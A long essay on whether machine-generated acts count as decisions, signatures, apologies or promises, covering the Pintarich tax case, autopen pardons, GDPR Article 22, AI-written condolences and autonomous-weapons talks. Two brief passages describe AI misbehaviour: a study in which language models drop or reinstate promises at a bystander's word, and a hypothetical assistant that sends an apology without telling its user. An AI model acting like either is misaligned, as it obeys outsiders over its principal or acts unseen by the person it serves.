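The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act expressly excludes wills. It also covers only dealings between two or more people, whereas a person makes a will alone. This helps explain why courts look more directly at what the testator, the person making the will, intended. They hold the carmaker to its computer's order because the supplier has relied on it, but nobody has given anything in return for a legacy. The testator is also dead when the will takes effect, so he cannot correct a mistake or explain what he meant.

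England's Wills Act 1837 requires the testator to sign the will, or somebody else to sign it in his presence and at his direction, with two witnesses. It must also appear that he intended the signature to give effect to the will. Some places have relaxed these formalities. In 2017 a court in Queensland accepted an unsent text message on a dead man's phone as his will, because it was satisfied that he had intended it to be one.

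Software may draft a will for a testator who reads and signs it. A program that rewrote the will every year, based on what it had learned about his affections, would differ because no person would be choosing who inherits. The law lets other people make some of these choices. A testator can let his trustees choose among his grandchildren, and an English court can make a will for someone who has lost the capacity to make one, but in each case a person makes the choice and has to answer for it.

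Marriage also depends on each spouse's consent. At a civil wedding in England, the couple must each say the required words in front of a registrar and witnesses, who can see whether either of them is unwilling or too drunk to understand. Montana allows members of the armed forces to marry by proxy. Catholic canon law also allows proxy marriage, under tight conditions. The absent spouse must authorise the proxy to marry one particular person, and if he withdraws his consent before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid even if neither the proxy nor the bride knows. In a sale, by contrast, a seller who had no way of knowing that the buyer's agent had lost his authority could often hold the buyer to the deal.

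A marriage proxy only conveys the groom's consent, so a program could in principle say the same words. But canon law requires the proxy to act in person. The program also couldn't choose the bride, because the groom has to name her himself.

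## Official decisions and signatures made by machines

Governments separate signing an official document from deciding what it does, much as a groom's proxy can speak for him at the wedding but cannot choose the bride. Clerks and computers routinely put officials' names on documents, which is fine as long as the official, or somebody he has authorised, decided what the document would do. The hard cases are those in which a document exists but nobody may have made that decision.

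### The tax letter

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and Ian Celantano, a tax officer, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

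Celantano typed details into one of hundreds of templates, and a computer system generated the letter and sent it from another place. Celantano did not read it before it went out. In the letter, which carried a Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January and said this "payout figure" included interest. The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. In May 2015 the office demanded another $344,604.90 in interest. It later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled part of the interest.

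The Federal Court of Australia, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), had to decide whether the letter had already cancelled the interest. If it had, the office had no power to decide the matter again. All three judges read the letter as Pintarich did, but he lost two to one. Judges Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He believed he lacked the authority to cancel it, because an internal policy capped officers at his level at $75,000, though he could legally have cancelled any amount. Nobody else had considered the request either, so no one had made the decision described in the letter.

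The majority took its two-part test from a case about whether a refugee tribunal's decision was already final. The tribunal member had signed his ruling and handed it to the staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The member had clearly made up his mind, so the judge had no reason to consider what would follow if he hadn't. Kerr, the dissenting judge in Pintarich's case, therefore thought the test a poor guide. He also pointed to a case in which two organisers applied to the Shire of Broome to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that by approving one application, the shire had decided to refuse the other, even without considering a refusal.

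Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano's letter passes because he had authority over the request, was dealing with it and meant to send a letter. Kerr did not think it mattered that Celantano had not intended the letter's wording. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, it would still have been the office's decision. Likewise, a court order that misstates what the judge intended is still an order until somebody corrects it.

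Kerr seems right that a mistaken decision is still a decision. It doesn't follow that Pintarich should have kept his money, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as having no effect and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to rely on that rule and argued only that there had been no decision, so the court never considered whether a decision made by such a mistake would have been valid.

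The majority accepted that the result might look unfair but thought such a case was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, because officials and automated systems increasingly depend on each other. He wrote that the usual picture of a decision, in which somebody thinks and then acts, "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He was also concerned for the bank, which might not have lent the money without the letter.

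If the tax office had been selling Pintarich a farm, the letter would probably have bound it, just as the agreement Zehmer wrote on a restaurant bill bound him. At the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue contract or estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. They then refused to let him add these arguments, because the tax office might have called different evidence at the trial if he had raised them there. Public Accountant (2018) reported that Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Another taxpayer with the same letter might therefore still win on contract or estoppel.

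### Statutes that let computers decide

If every official decision needed a mental process, a fully automated one would not count as a decision. Parliament can change this by statute. In 2001 Australia amended its social security law to let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) describes a desktop review that found similar provisions in 46 Acts.

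The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a computer may make an administrative decision under legislation only with express legislative authority. The statute must also nominate, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility, typically the minister or the head of the department. It usually does so by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. This is an example of Searle's formula that X counts as Y. The department head is in much the same position as Ibn Abidin's hunter, who counts as the slaughterer even if he is asleep when the deer runs onto his sickle.

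A provision like this works well enough when the computer applies a formula to somebody's income, since a clerk would only have done the same arithmetic. It is less convincing when the statute calls for judgement, such as whether a person is fit to hold a licence or has made reasonable efforts. Parliament can treat the department head as having decided that a person's efforts were inadequate even if nobody considered them. OPC tells departments to take legal advice before automating such decisions, and parliamentary committees check whether a program will apply fixed criteria to cases that somebody should judge individually.

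Much of the pressure for reform comes from Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed debts from welfare recipients. In 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme had been unlawful and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with published rules and algorithms and a clear path to review. The government consulted the public the following year but had not produced the framework by September 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, then introduced a bill. Her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), complained that for most of a year an algorithm had determined aged-care funding and no human could override its mistakes. Her bill would require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases. The government was unlikely to support it, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined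 health care* (2026), an article on her website.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers, in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, note that the requirement can apply even if a person makes the final decision.

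These measures would not clearly have helped Pintarich. Nobody had authorised the template program to cancel interest, so a provision attributing a computer's authorised decisions to an official would not have applied. He needed a rule that prevents an agency from disowning a letter that a citizen has reasonably relied on. Parliament could write such a rule without mentioning computers, since a careless typist can cause the same harm.

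### The president's pen

The letter to Pintarich was unsigned, but the court said this made no difference to the case. Under Australian tax law, the commissioner can delegate the decision and the letter needs no signature. The American Constitution is stricter about bills passed by Congress. A president who approves a bill "shall sign it" and may not delegate the approval.

The president can leave the signing of a bill to somebody else. In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether he could sign a bill with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature with a real pen. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) that he could, provided that he had made the decision himself. The opinion is not a court ruling.

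The opinion relied on an old rule of English law that one person can sign for another. A 1632 case recognised that one forest officer could put a single seal on the court's rolls for all the others if they agreed. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt held that a man could have someone else write his name on a bill of exchange, and that this was the same as writing it himself. The signer generally had to write the name of the man he was acting for, and most courts held that a deed was void if an agent signed it in his own name. These rules make sense if the purpose of a signature is to show whose act the document is. Under Jewish law, by contrast, witnesses to a bill of divorce have to form the letters with their own movements.

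A travelling president can therefore approve a bill by telephone while an aide in Washington operates the machine. Barack Obama had a bill signed this way in 2011. That prompted a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *What Does “Sign” Mean?*, which quotes the 2005 opinion.

Pardons depend even less on a signature, because the clause of the Constitution that lets the president grant them does not mention one. James Rosemond, a prisoner, claimed that Donald Trump had commuted his sentence during a phone call in 2020. In 2024 a federal appeals court said that the Constitution does not require clemency to be in writing. Rosemond still lost, because what Trump had said on the call did not amount to granting clemency, and showed at most that he wanted to help. Pintarich's case was different because there was a document, but no decision behind it.

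### The dispute over Biden's pardons

In March 2025 Trump declared that pardons granted by his predecessor, Joe Biden, were void. They included those for Anthony Fauci, the former head of a national research institute, and for members of Congress who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. JURIST's *US President Trump claims Biden’s pardons void due to autopen signatures* quotes Trump's post, which said that Biden had not signed the pardons "but, more importantly, he did not know anything about them!"

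Trump's serious legal claim comes after "more importantly." If aides chose whom to pardon and ran the machine without Biden's knowledge, the 2005 opinion does not protect the pardons, because it allows a president to delegate only the signature. Trump's argument therefore depends on what Biden knew and decided.

Biden says he made the decisions. In a July 2025 interview with The New York Times, he and his aides said that for large groups of prisoners he had approved the standards for reducing sentences, but not each name. Prison officials kept supplying information that led to small changes in the list, and staff used the autopen to sign the final version.

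On this account, the group commutations rested on a batch intention, which alone should not make them invalid. In 1977 Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam draft evaders by describing the offence and the years, and he could not have known who all of them were. It is harder to say how much of the choice Biden left to others. An aide who removes a prisoner for not meeting the standard is applying the president's decision, much as a bank applies a tenant's standing order, but an aide who settles what the standard means may be making part of the decision himself. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) describes emails that show Justice Department officials struggling to interpret and correct some of Biden's grants. This suggests that some of the wording was unclear, but Biden could have made a decision and still expressed it badly.

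Standards cannot explain an individual pardon such as Fauci's, which requires that Biden chose Fauci. The evidence of that choice is likely to be what he told his aides and what they wrote down. *Scoop* (2025) reports that internal emails obtained by Axios show senior Biden administration officials repeatedly questioning how his team decided on controversial pardons and used the autopen. These complaints are evidence of a disorderly process, but they don't establish that Biden did not know the result. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee alleged that the use of the autopen was a huge scandal. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) replied in a memo that the majority had produced no evidence for its allegations against Biden.

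The Justice Department investigated whether aides had used an autopen without Biden's full knowledge or authorisation. News outlets reported in March 2026 that it had quietly closed the inquiry, but a senior official said the next day that it was continuing (Wehner and Spunt, 2026, *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe*). The official added that Biden was unlikely to face criminal charges. Experienced prosecutors had doubted from the start that there was nearly enough evidence for charges, according to a New York Times report carried by TribLive. The lack of evidence for a crime doesn't prove that every pardon was valid, but it leaves anyone trying to overturn one with little to rely on.

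On 2 December 2025, Trump went further and declared that every document signed by the autopen under Biden was "null, void, and of no further force or effect" (quoted in Lucas, 2025, *What’s Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?*). This argument is weaker than his March one because it would cancel even documents that Biden had read and approved. It also conflicts with the 2005 opinion. A president can withdraw his predecessor's executive orders however they were signed, so the declaration matters most for pardons and commutations. Jacobson (2025) explains in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons* that a president cannot revoke these by himself and that recipients could go to court, where precedent would support them.

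No court appears to have ruled on the autopen pardons. In February 2026 a judge ruled in favour of 20 prisoners whose death sentences Biden had commuted, but the case concerned their transfer to a harsher prison (The Washington Times, 2026). Even Green (2026), who thinks the pardons are unconstitutional, complained in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* that nothing had changed after Trump's declaration and that none of the freed prisoners had been rearrested.

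Trump's pardons show how little a signature proves. In November 2025 the Justice Department posted several of them online with identical signatures (Mustian, Slodysko and Brown, 2025, *Trump, who mocked Biden’s use of autopen, caught posting identical signatures*). The department blamed a technical error and replaced the copies. The pardons would have been valid even if a machine had signed them, as long as Trump had decided to grant them. Even a handwritten signature is weak evidence of a decision if the president signs a stack of papers without asking what is in them.

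Austin distrusted appeals to an inward act because they let people escape their own words. Here the president stands by his words, and his successor wants to disown them. If a successor's doubts about what a president was thinking were enough to void a pardon, it would be secure only until the next election. This is a good reason to presume that an official grant reflects the president's decision and to require challengers to prove otherwise. The presumption could still fail if, for example, aides testified that they had never told the president about a particular name.

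### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can also give their own view and contest the decision.

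A company might avoid all this by having one business do the calculation and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for information about the score and asked it to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It said that it only produced a number and that its customers made the decisions.

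The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have owed her no explanation.

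The ruling has the odd result that whether a score is a decision depends on how someone else uses it. If SCHUFA sent the same number to two banks, and one followed it almost automatically while the other treated it as a minor consideration, SCHUFA would have made a decision about the borrower only in the first case. The court also did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The ruling would presumably cover a score if the bank refused 97% of low-scoring applicants, but it might not if the bank refused 60%.

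SCHUFA's score involved no mental process of reaching a conclusion, so it would not be a decision under the test in Pintarich's case. The Australian judges in that case were asking whether an official had exercised his power, while the European judges were asking whether somebody needed protection from a machine. Saying that the machine's output cannot be a decision because the machine has no mind would defeat the European court's purpose.

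The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can infringe it even if nobody has complained. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that a person is entitled to an explanation of how her data led to the result. The customer in that case had been refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy her right to an explanation by handing over a complex formula, and if it claimed trade secrecy, a court or regulator had to weigh that claim against her right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

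A breach of Article 22 doesn't entitle the applicant to a loan. She may obtain a human review, an explanation or compensation, and a regulator may fine the company, but the bank can reconsider her application and refuse it again. Declaring the first refusal void would not help her much either, because she would still have no loan.

### Who gains if there was no decision

The rule that there is no decision without a mind can help or harm a person, depending on what the machine has sent them. Suppose a faulty program in a benefits agency sends two letters that no official has considered. One cancels Anna's €10,000 debt, and the other orders Ben to repay €10,000. Assume that the cancellation and the order both require an official's decision, and that no statute treats the program's output as one.

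Under the majority's test in Pintarich, neither letter contains a decision. Anna still owes the money, even if she has already spent her savings. Ben's letter doesn't oblige him to pay, though he may pay anyway if he doesn't know that. Under Kerr's approach, both letters probably count as decisions until somebody properly sets them aside. This protects Anna unless the agency can show that the decision was invalid, but Ben has to challenge the order. In Robodebt, the agency did a great deal of harm before such challenges stopped it.

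Article 22 is designed for people in Ben's position. If a program alone decided that he must repay, he can object that the agency had no right to leave the decision to it. Where the law allows automation, he can use the safeguards it provides. Anna would have no reason to object, and the article would not help her if an official later reviewed her case and restored the debt. She would need another rule, such as estoppel or the protection that many European countries give to people who trust an official letter in good faith.

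## Apologies, condolences and promises written by AI

If a woman learns that ChatGPT wrote her brother's apology for missing their father's funeral, she cannot ask a court whether he has apologised, as a taxpayer can ask whether a letter contained a decision. She has to decide for herself what the apology was worth, and she may well say that it was no apology at all.

That is a stronger complaint than insincerity. On Searle's account, a promise is sincere if the speaker intends to keep it. Similarly, an apology expresses regret for something the speaker did, and it is sincere if he feels that regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the link between promising and intending by noting that it would be absurd to promise to read *Middlemarch* and add that one has no intention of doing so. It would be just as odd to say "I apologise, but I'm not sorry". Yet someone who keeps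 the second half to himself has still promised or apologised. Austin called this an abuse of the act rather than a misfire, in which the act is not performed at all.

A boy who mutters "sorry" to his sister because their father is standing over him has apologised, though badly, but when a parrot says "sorry", nobody has apologised.

An insincere apology leaves its recipient with much less than an insincere promise does. A man who promises to pay £100 without meaning to still owes the money. If he apologises without regret, he may have admitted a fault that he can't easily deny later, but the other person mostly wanted the regret. Once she learns there was none, she has little reason to care whether the apology was defective or was no apology at all. This is probably why people so readily say that a delegated apology doesn't count.

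### The Vanderbilt email

In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later, the diversity office of Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students and staff about the shooting. In small print at the bottom, the office described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT and cited it as a "personal communication", a label academics use for sources such as private letters. Two deans and a graduate student signed the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023).

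HuffPost quotes Laith Kayat, a Vanderbilt student whose sister attended Michigan State. He saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The email, written using ChatGPT, had urged its readers to reflect on the shooting at Michigan State. *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2023) reports that Nicole Joseph, one of the deans, apologised the next evening for "poor judgment". She said the office believed in the email's message, but that using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* (Castillo, 2023) reports that two deans stepped back from their duties during a review.

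Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, asks what was wrong with outsourcing the letter if its content was not insincere. The senders had decided to respond to the deaths, signed the letter and stood by its message afterwards. If they felt any of the sympathy they expressed, they offered condolences by Searle's standard. They had not hidden their use of ChatGPT either.

The email was bland, and 6abc contrasts it with a more personal statement from the university's vice provost the day before. But a committee without any software could have written something equally bland, and people would soon have forgotten it. People remembered this one because the small print suggested that nobody in the office had spent much time thinking about the dead students. The small print didn't prove this, since grieving people can also write badly. Joseph's apology had the opposite weakness, because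 nothing in its wording could show readers that a person had written it.

### What people think once they know

In experiments, people tend to like a message until they learn that AI wrote it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague or one of two job applications. ChatGPT had generated all the emails, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word and another that a chatbot had. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. The group told that Alex had written the email gave ratings 1.69 standard deviations higher, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

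A third group, which heard nothing about who wrote the email, gave almost the same ratings as the group that believed Alex wrote it (the difference of 0.07 was not statistically significant). A fourth group heard that either Alex or an AI might have written it, and its ratings implied that people thought there was only about a 19% chance that an AI did. Yet 46% of all participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

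Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, with 654 people, included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that participants again rated the sender lower when they knew AI had written the message. Two beliefs fully accounted for the lower ratings: that the sender had made little mental effort, and that the message did not accurately reflect the sender's feelings. Both experiments used imagined situations, so people might judge a real friend more or less harshly.

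*The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) compared ChatGPT with a human ghostwriter. The 120 participants read a warm note that a friend had sent, with flowers, to a woman in hospital who had either just given birth or was dying. They rated the note from 1 to 5, learned who had really written it, and rated it again. Forty people judged each version.

| Who had written the note | Authenticity, before and after | Respect, before and after |
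|---|---|---|
| The friend herself | 3.83, then 4.35 | 4.42, then 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78, then 2.08 | 4.42, then 3.40 |
| The florist | 3.80, then 2.15 | 4.35, then 3.60 |

On authenticity, ChatGPT did barely worse than the florist, and with 40 people in each group the difference means very little, although Dorigoni and Giardino emphasise that ChatGPT did worst. Participants seem to have minded mainly that the friend hadn't written the note. The drop may also be exaggerated, because people who rate the same note twice can guess what the researchers expect.

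*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies to their own emotional situations. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the researchers said a human had written them. Ratings fell if participants suspected that AI had helped the supposed human. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because advice can be good whoever gives it, but an expression of sympathy is worth little if nobody feels it.

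The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic than language written by humans, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. These effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people who knew the true source of each reply felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

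### Can a machine assert or promise anything?

In most of these experiments, a person supposedly sent the message. When a chatbot answers a question on its own, it is less clear that anyone has said anything. Philosophers have mostly discussed this for assertions, which are simpler than promises or apologies.

Many deny that chatbots can assert anything, on the grounds that assertion requires beliefs and an intention to communicate them. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that understanding other minds depends on understanding causes, and that language models cannot understand causes. The second claim is about what models can learn, so a model that understood causes would refute it.

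Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe something, and must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for accuracy may fix that, but the model still fails the second. A user who catches a chatbot in an error can do little more than stop using it, whereas a witness who lies can lose her reputation or go to prison.

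Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI to make assertions by proxy. If an airline's chatbot states the baggage limit, the airline has told the passenger what the limit is. Löhr's objection to treating the owner as the real speaker applies mainly to assistants that have learned to say things the owner never foresaw.

Others doubt that the question matters much. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses an airport loudspeaker announcement that an employee or a computer might make in the same words. Even if only the employee really asserts anything, her beliefs may not affect how passengers learn from the announcement. The computer's version would then be a "quasi-assertion" that informs them just as well.

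This seems right about information, but not about promises. Passengers who are told that their flight will wait for them need somebody to owe them the wait, not just a reliable forecast, so that they have a claim if the plane leaves. An airline can take on that obligation through its software, much as a carmaker can be bound by its computer's order for brake pads. If no person or company is bound by the words, the machine itself would have to owe the passengers the wait.

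Machines are not yet very good at tracking what they would owe, or to whom. Only the person who receives a promise can release the speaker from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept a promise even after its recipient had released them from it. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed when a bystander reinstated a promise.

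A person who behaved like this would seem not to understand promising. But the mistakes look fixable if an agent is given the rule about release and keeps a record of its promises. It could then manage them as carefully as a good secretary manages her employer's appointments. The secretary doesn't owe those meetings to anyone, though, and keeping a record wouldn't by itself make the agent owe anything either.

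### Why apologising is harder

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots could not apologise even if they could make assertions. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot, which had no record of giving the answer, replied that it was "really sorry" and asked what the topic had been.

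Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full apology, which lists twelve typical features. The features include acknowledging what happened, accepting blame that is really one's own, identifying the principle one broke, committing to do better, and feeling sorrow or guilt. Smith treats these as an ideal, so an apology can lack some of them and still be an apology. The recorded apology a customer hears while on hold with her bank has almost none of them. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is better worded than the recording but no better as an apology.

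Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could pretend that a chatbot is sorry. Pretending can be useful with assertions. People who use Orion's belt to find a star needn't believe in the hunter, because the pretence directs them to something real. Treating a chatbot's output as testimony can likewise teach a user something about the world. But pretending that the chatbot regrets a mistake teaches her only what to imagine about it. They concede that this could change if chatbots apologised only for real mistakes, and more profusely for worse ones, because the apology would then carry information.

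Their argument from memory is weaker. They say that chatbots cannot commit to reform partly because many remember nothing from one conversation to the next, though they accept that some do. A chatbot that remembered the $130 mistake and never repeated it would give the user much of the benefit of reform, and she might prefer that to remorse. It would still be a repair, like a manufacturer's fix for a faulty toaster, and she could welcome it without taking it as an apology.

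A company can apologise through a chatbot, but often only in a weak sense. Suppose its chatbot apologises to a customer at 3 a.m. for a lost parcel, before anyone at the company knows the parcel is missing. The managers who set up the chatbot may regret lost parcels in general and intend it to apologise for them, which gives its words about as much weight as a bank's recorded apology. A manager who reads the complaint in the morning and writes to the customer can regret losing her parcel in particular.

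### Cards, secretaries and speechwriters

Long before ChatGPT, people sent one another messages they hadn't written. A widow may keep a printed sympathy card for years, and few people think less of a president for employing speechwriters.

Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous*, attribute the difference to honesty. In five experiments, they asked people to imagine sending heartfelt messages. People felt guilty about passing off AI's words as their own, and just as guilty if a friend had secretly written the message. They felt no guilt about preprinted cards, because everybody knows the sender only chose the card. The florist's poor ratings also suggest that secret ghostwriting was never very acceptable.

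Dishonesty can't fully explain why people object to these messages, since Vanderbilt's deans disclosed that they had used AI. In six studies with 3,935 British people, Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that participants judged AI users most harshly for using it on tasks such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They still thought less of users who were open about it and gave good reasons. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises the studies.

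Older kinds of help with these messages still left the sender with something to do. Someone who buys a sympathy card knows who has died, thinks about which card would suit the widow, and signs it. An executive who tells his secretary to send Mrs Lee flowers because her husband has died does less, but he has still taken in the news and decided to respond. A politician who delivers a speechwriter's apology has to say it in front of people who know what he did and can hold him to it.

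A person using AI can do all this too. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher studied apologies between colleagues. According to Zhu and Molnar's summary, people found apologies written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but limited help with translation or grammar had a smaller effect. If a man knows what he did wrong, says so in poor English and has software correct the English, he has plainly apologised.

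The brother who missed the funeral did less than that. Suppose he typed "write an apology to my sister", read the result and sent it. If he is sorry, he has probably apologised, but he has skipped the work of deciding what to be sorry for. People often discover what they did wrong by trying to write it down. He may have apologised for leaving her to bury their father alone when so far he regrets only that she is angry. In that case he has expressed a regret he doesn't have, unless reading the text helps him see what he did.

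Suppose he has told an AI assistant to keep his relationships in good order. It detects from his sister's messages that she is upset, and it sends the apology without telling him. He has expressed no regret about the funeral, and the assistant has no standing to apologise because it did nothing to her. His general instruction can't supply the missing regret. He can arrange next year's rent in advance because he already knows what he will owe, but he can't regret hurting his sister before he knows that he has. Going by Zhu and Molnar's results, she will probably assume that he wrote the message himself. She may even forgive him while he is still unaware that she was hurt or that an apology was sent.

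## Lethal force and the demand for meaningful human control

A person killed by a weapon is dead whether or not anyone intended it, whereas an apology may not count as one unless someone meant it. So the demand for a human element in killing is mostly about what people may do and who is responsible for it. It is also partly about validity, because the law of war gives some killings a special status. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has not committed murder, while a civilian who does the same may have. Governments now have to decide what that law requires when a machine picks the target.

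The UN usually describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Navies have used similar weapons for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Most of the debate is about weapons that would choose which people to attack.

### Control or judgement

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over each individual attack. It thought that hardly anyone would defend a weapon under no human control, and that someone who presses a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen does not really have control. The word "meaningful" excluded that second case and left negotiators to define the rest. Richard Moyes,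 one of the group's founders, later proposed that the technology should be predictable and reliable, the user should have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a human should be able to act in time, and somebody should be accountable.

The US Defense Department uses a different phrase. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States defended the phrase by pointing out that an operator who approved a weapon's suggestions by reflex could control every part of the weapon and still exercise almost no judgment.

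This is a fair point, but Article 36 had already made the same complaint about the button. The two phrases differ in how they apply to a commander who thinks hard once, launches a weapon whose behaviour she knows, and then leaves it alone. She has exercised judgement over the use of force, but it is much more doubtful that she has controlled each attack, because her decision is a batch intention covering targets she has not seen.

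### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

In September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted a text that could become the basis for negotiations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed references to explaining and tracing a system's choices. The text still says that complying with international law takes human control and judgement, which was the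 campaigners' idea, but it no longer includes much of what Moyes had used to define that idea. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the text a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

The treaty's review conference in November had to decide whether to start writing legal rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), who supports binding rules, describes the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft proposed to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

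The 128 member countries gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft this instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

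The UN General Assembly offers another route to a treaty because it decides by majority. It started the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out of a treaty negotiated the same way.

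The United States is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June, but the new version had not appeared by late September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners received their deadlines in December.

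### What AI companies refused

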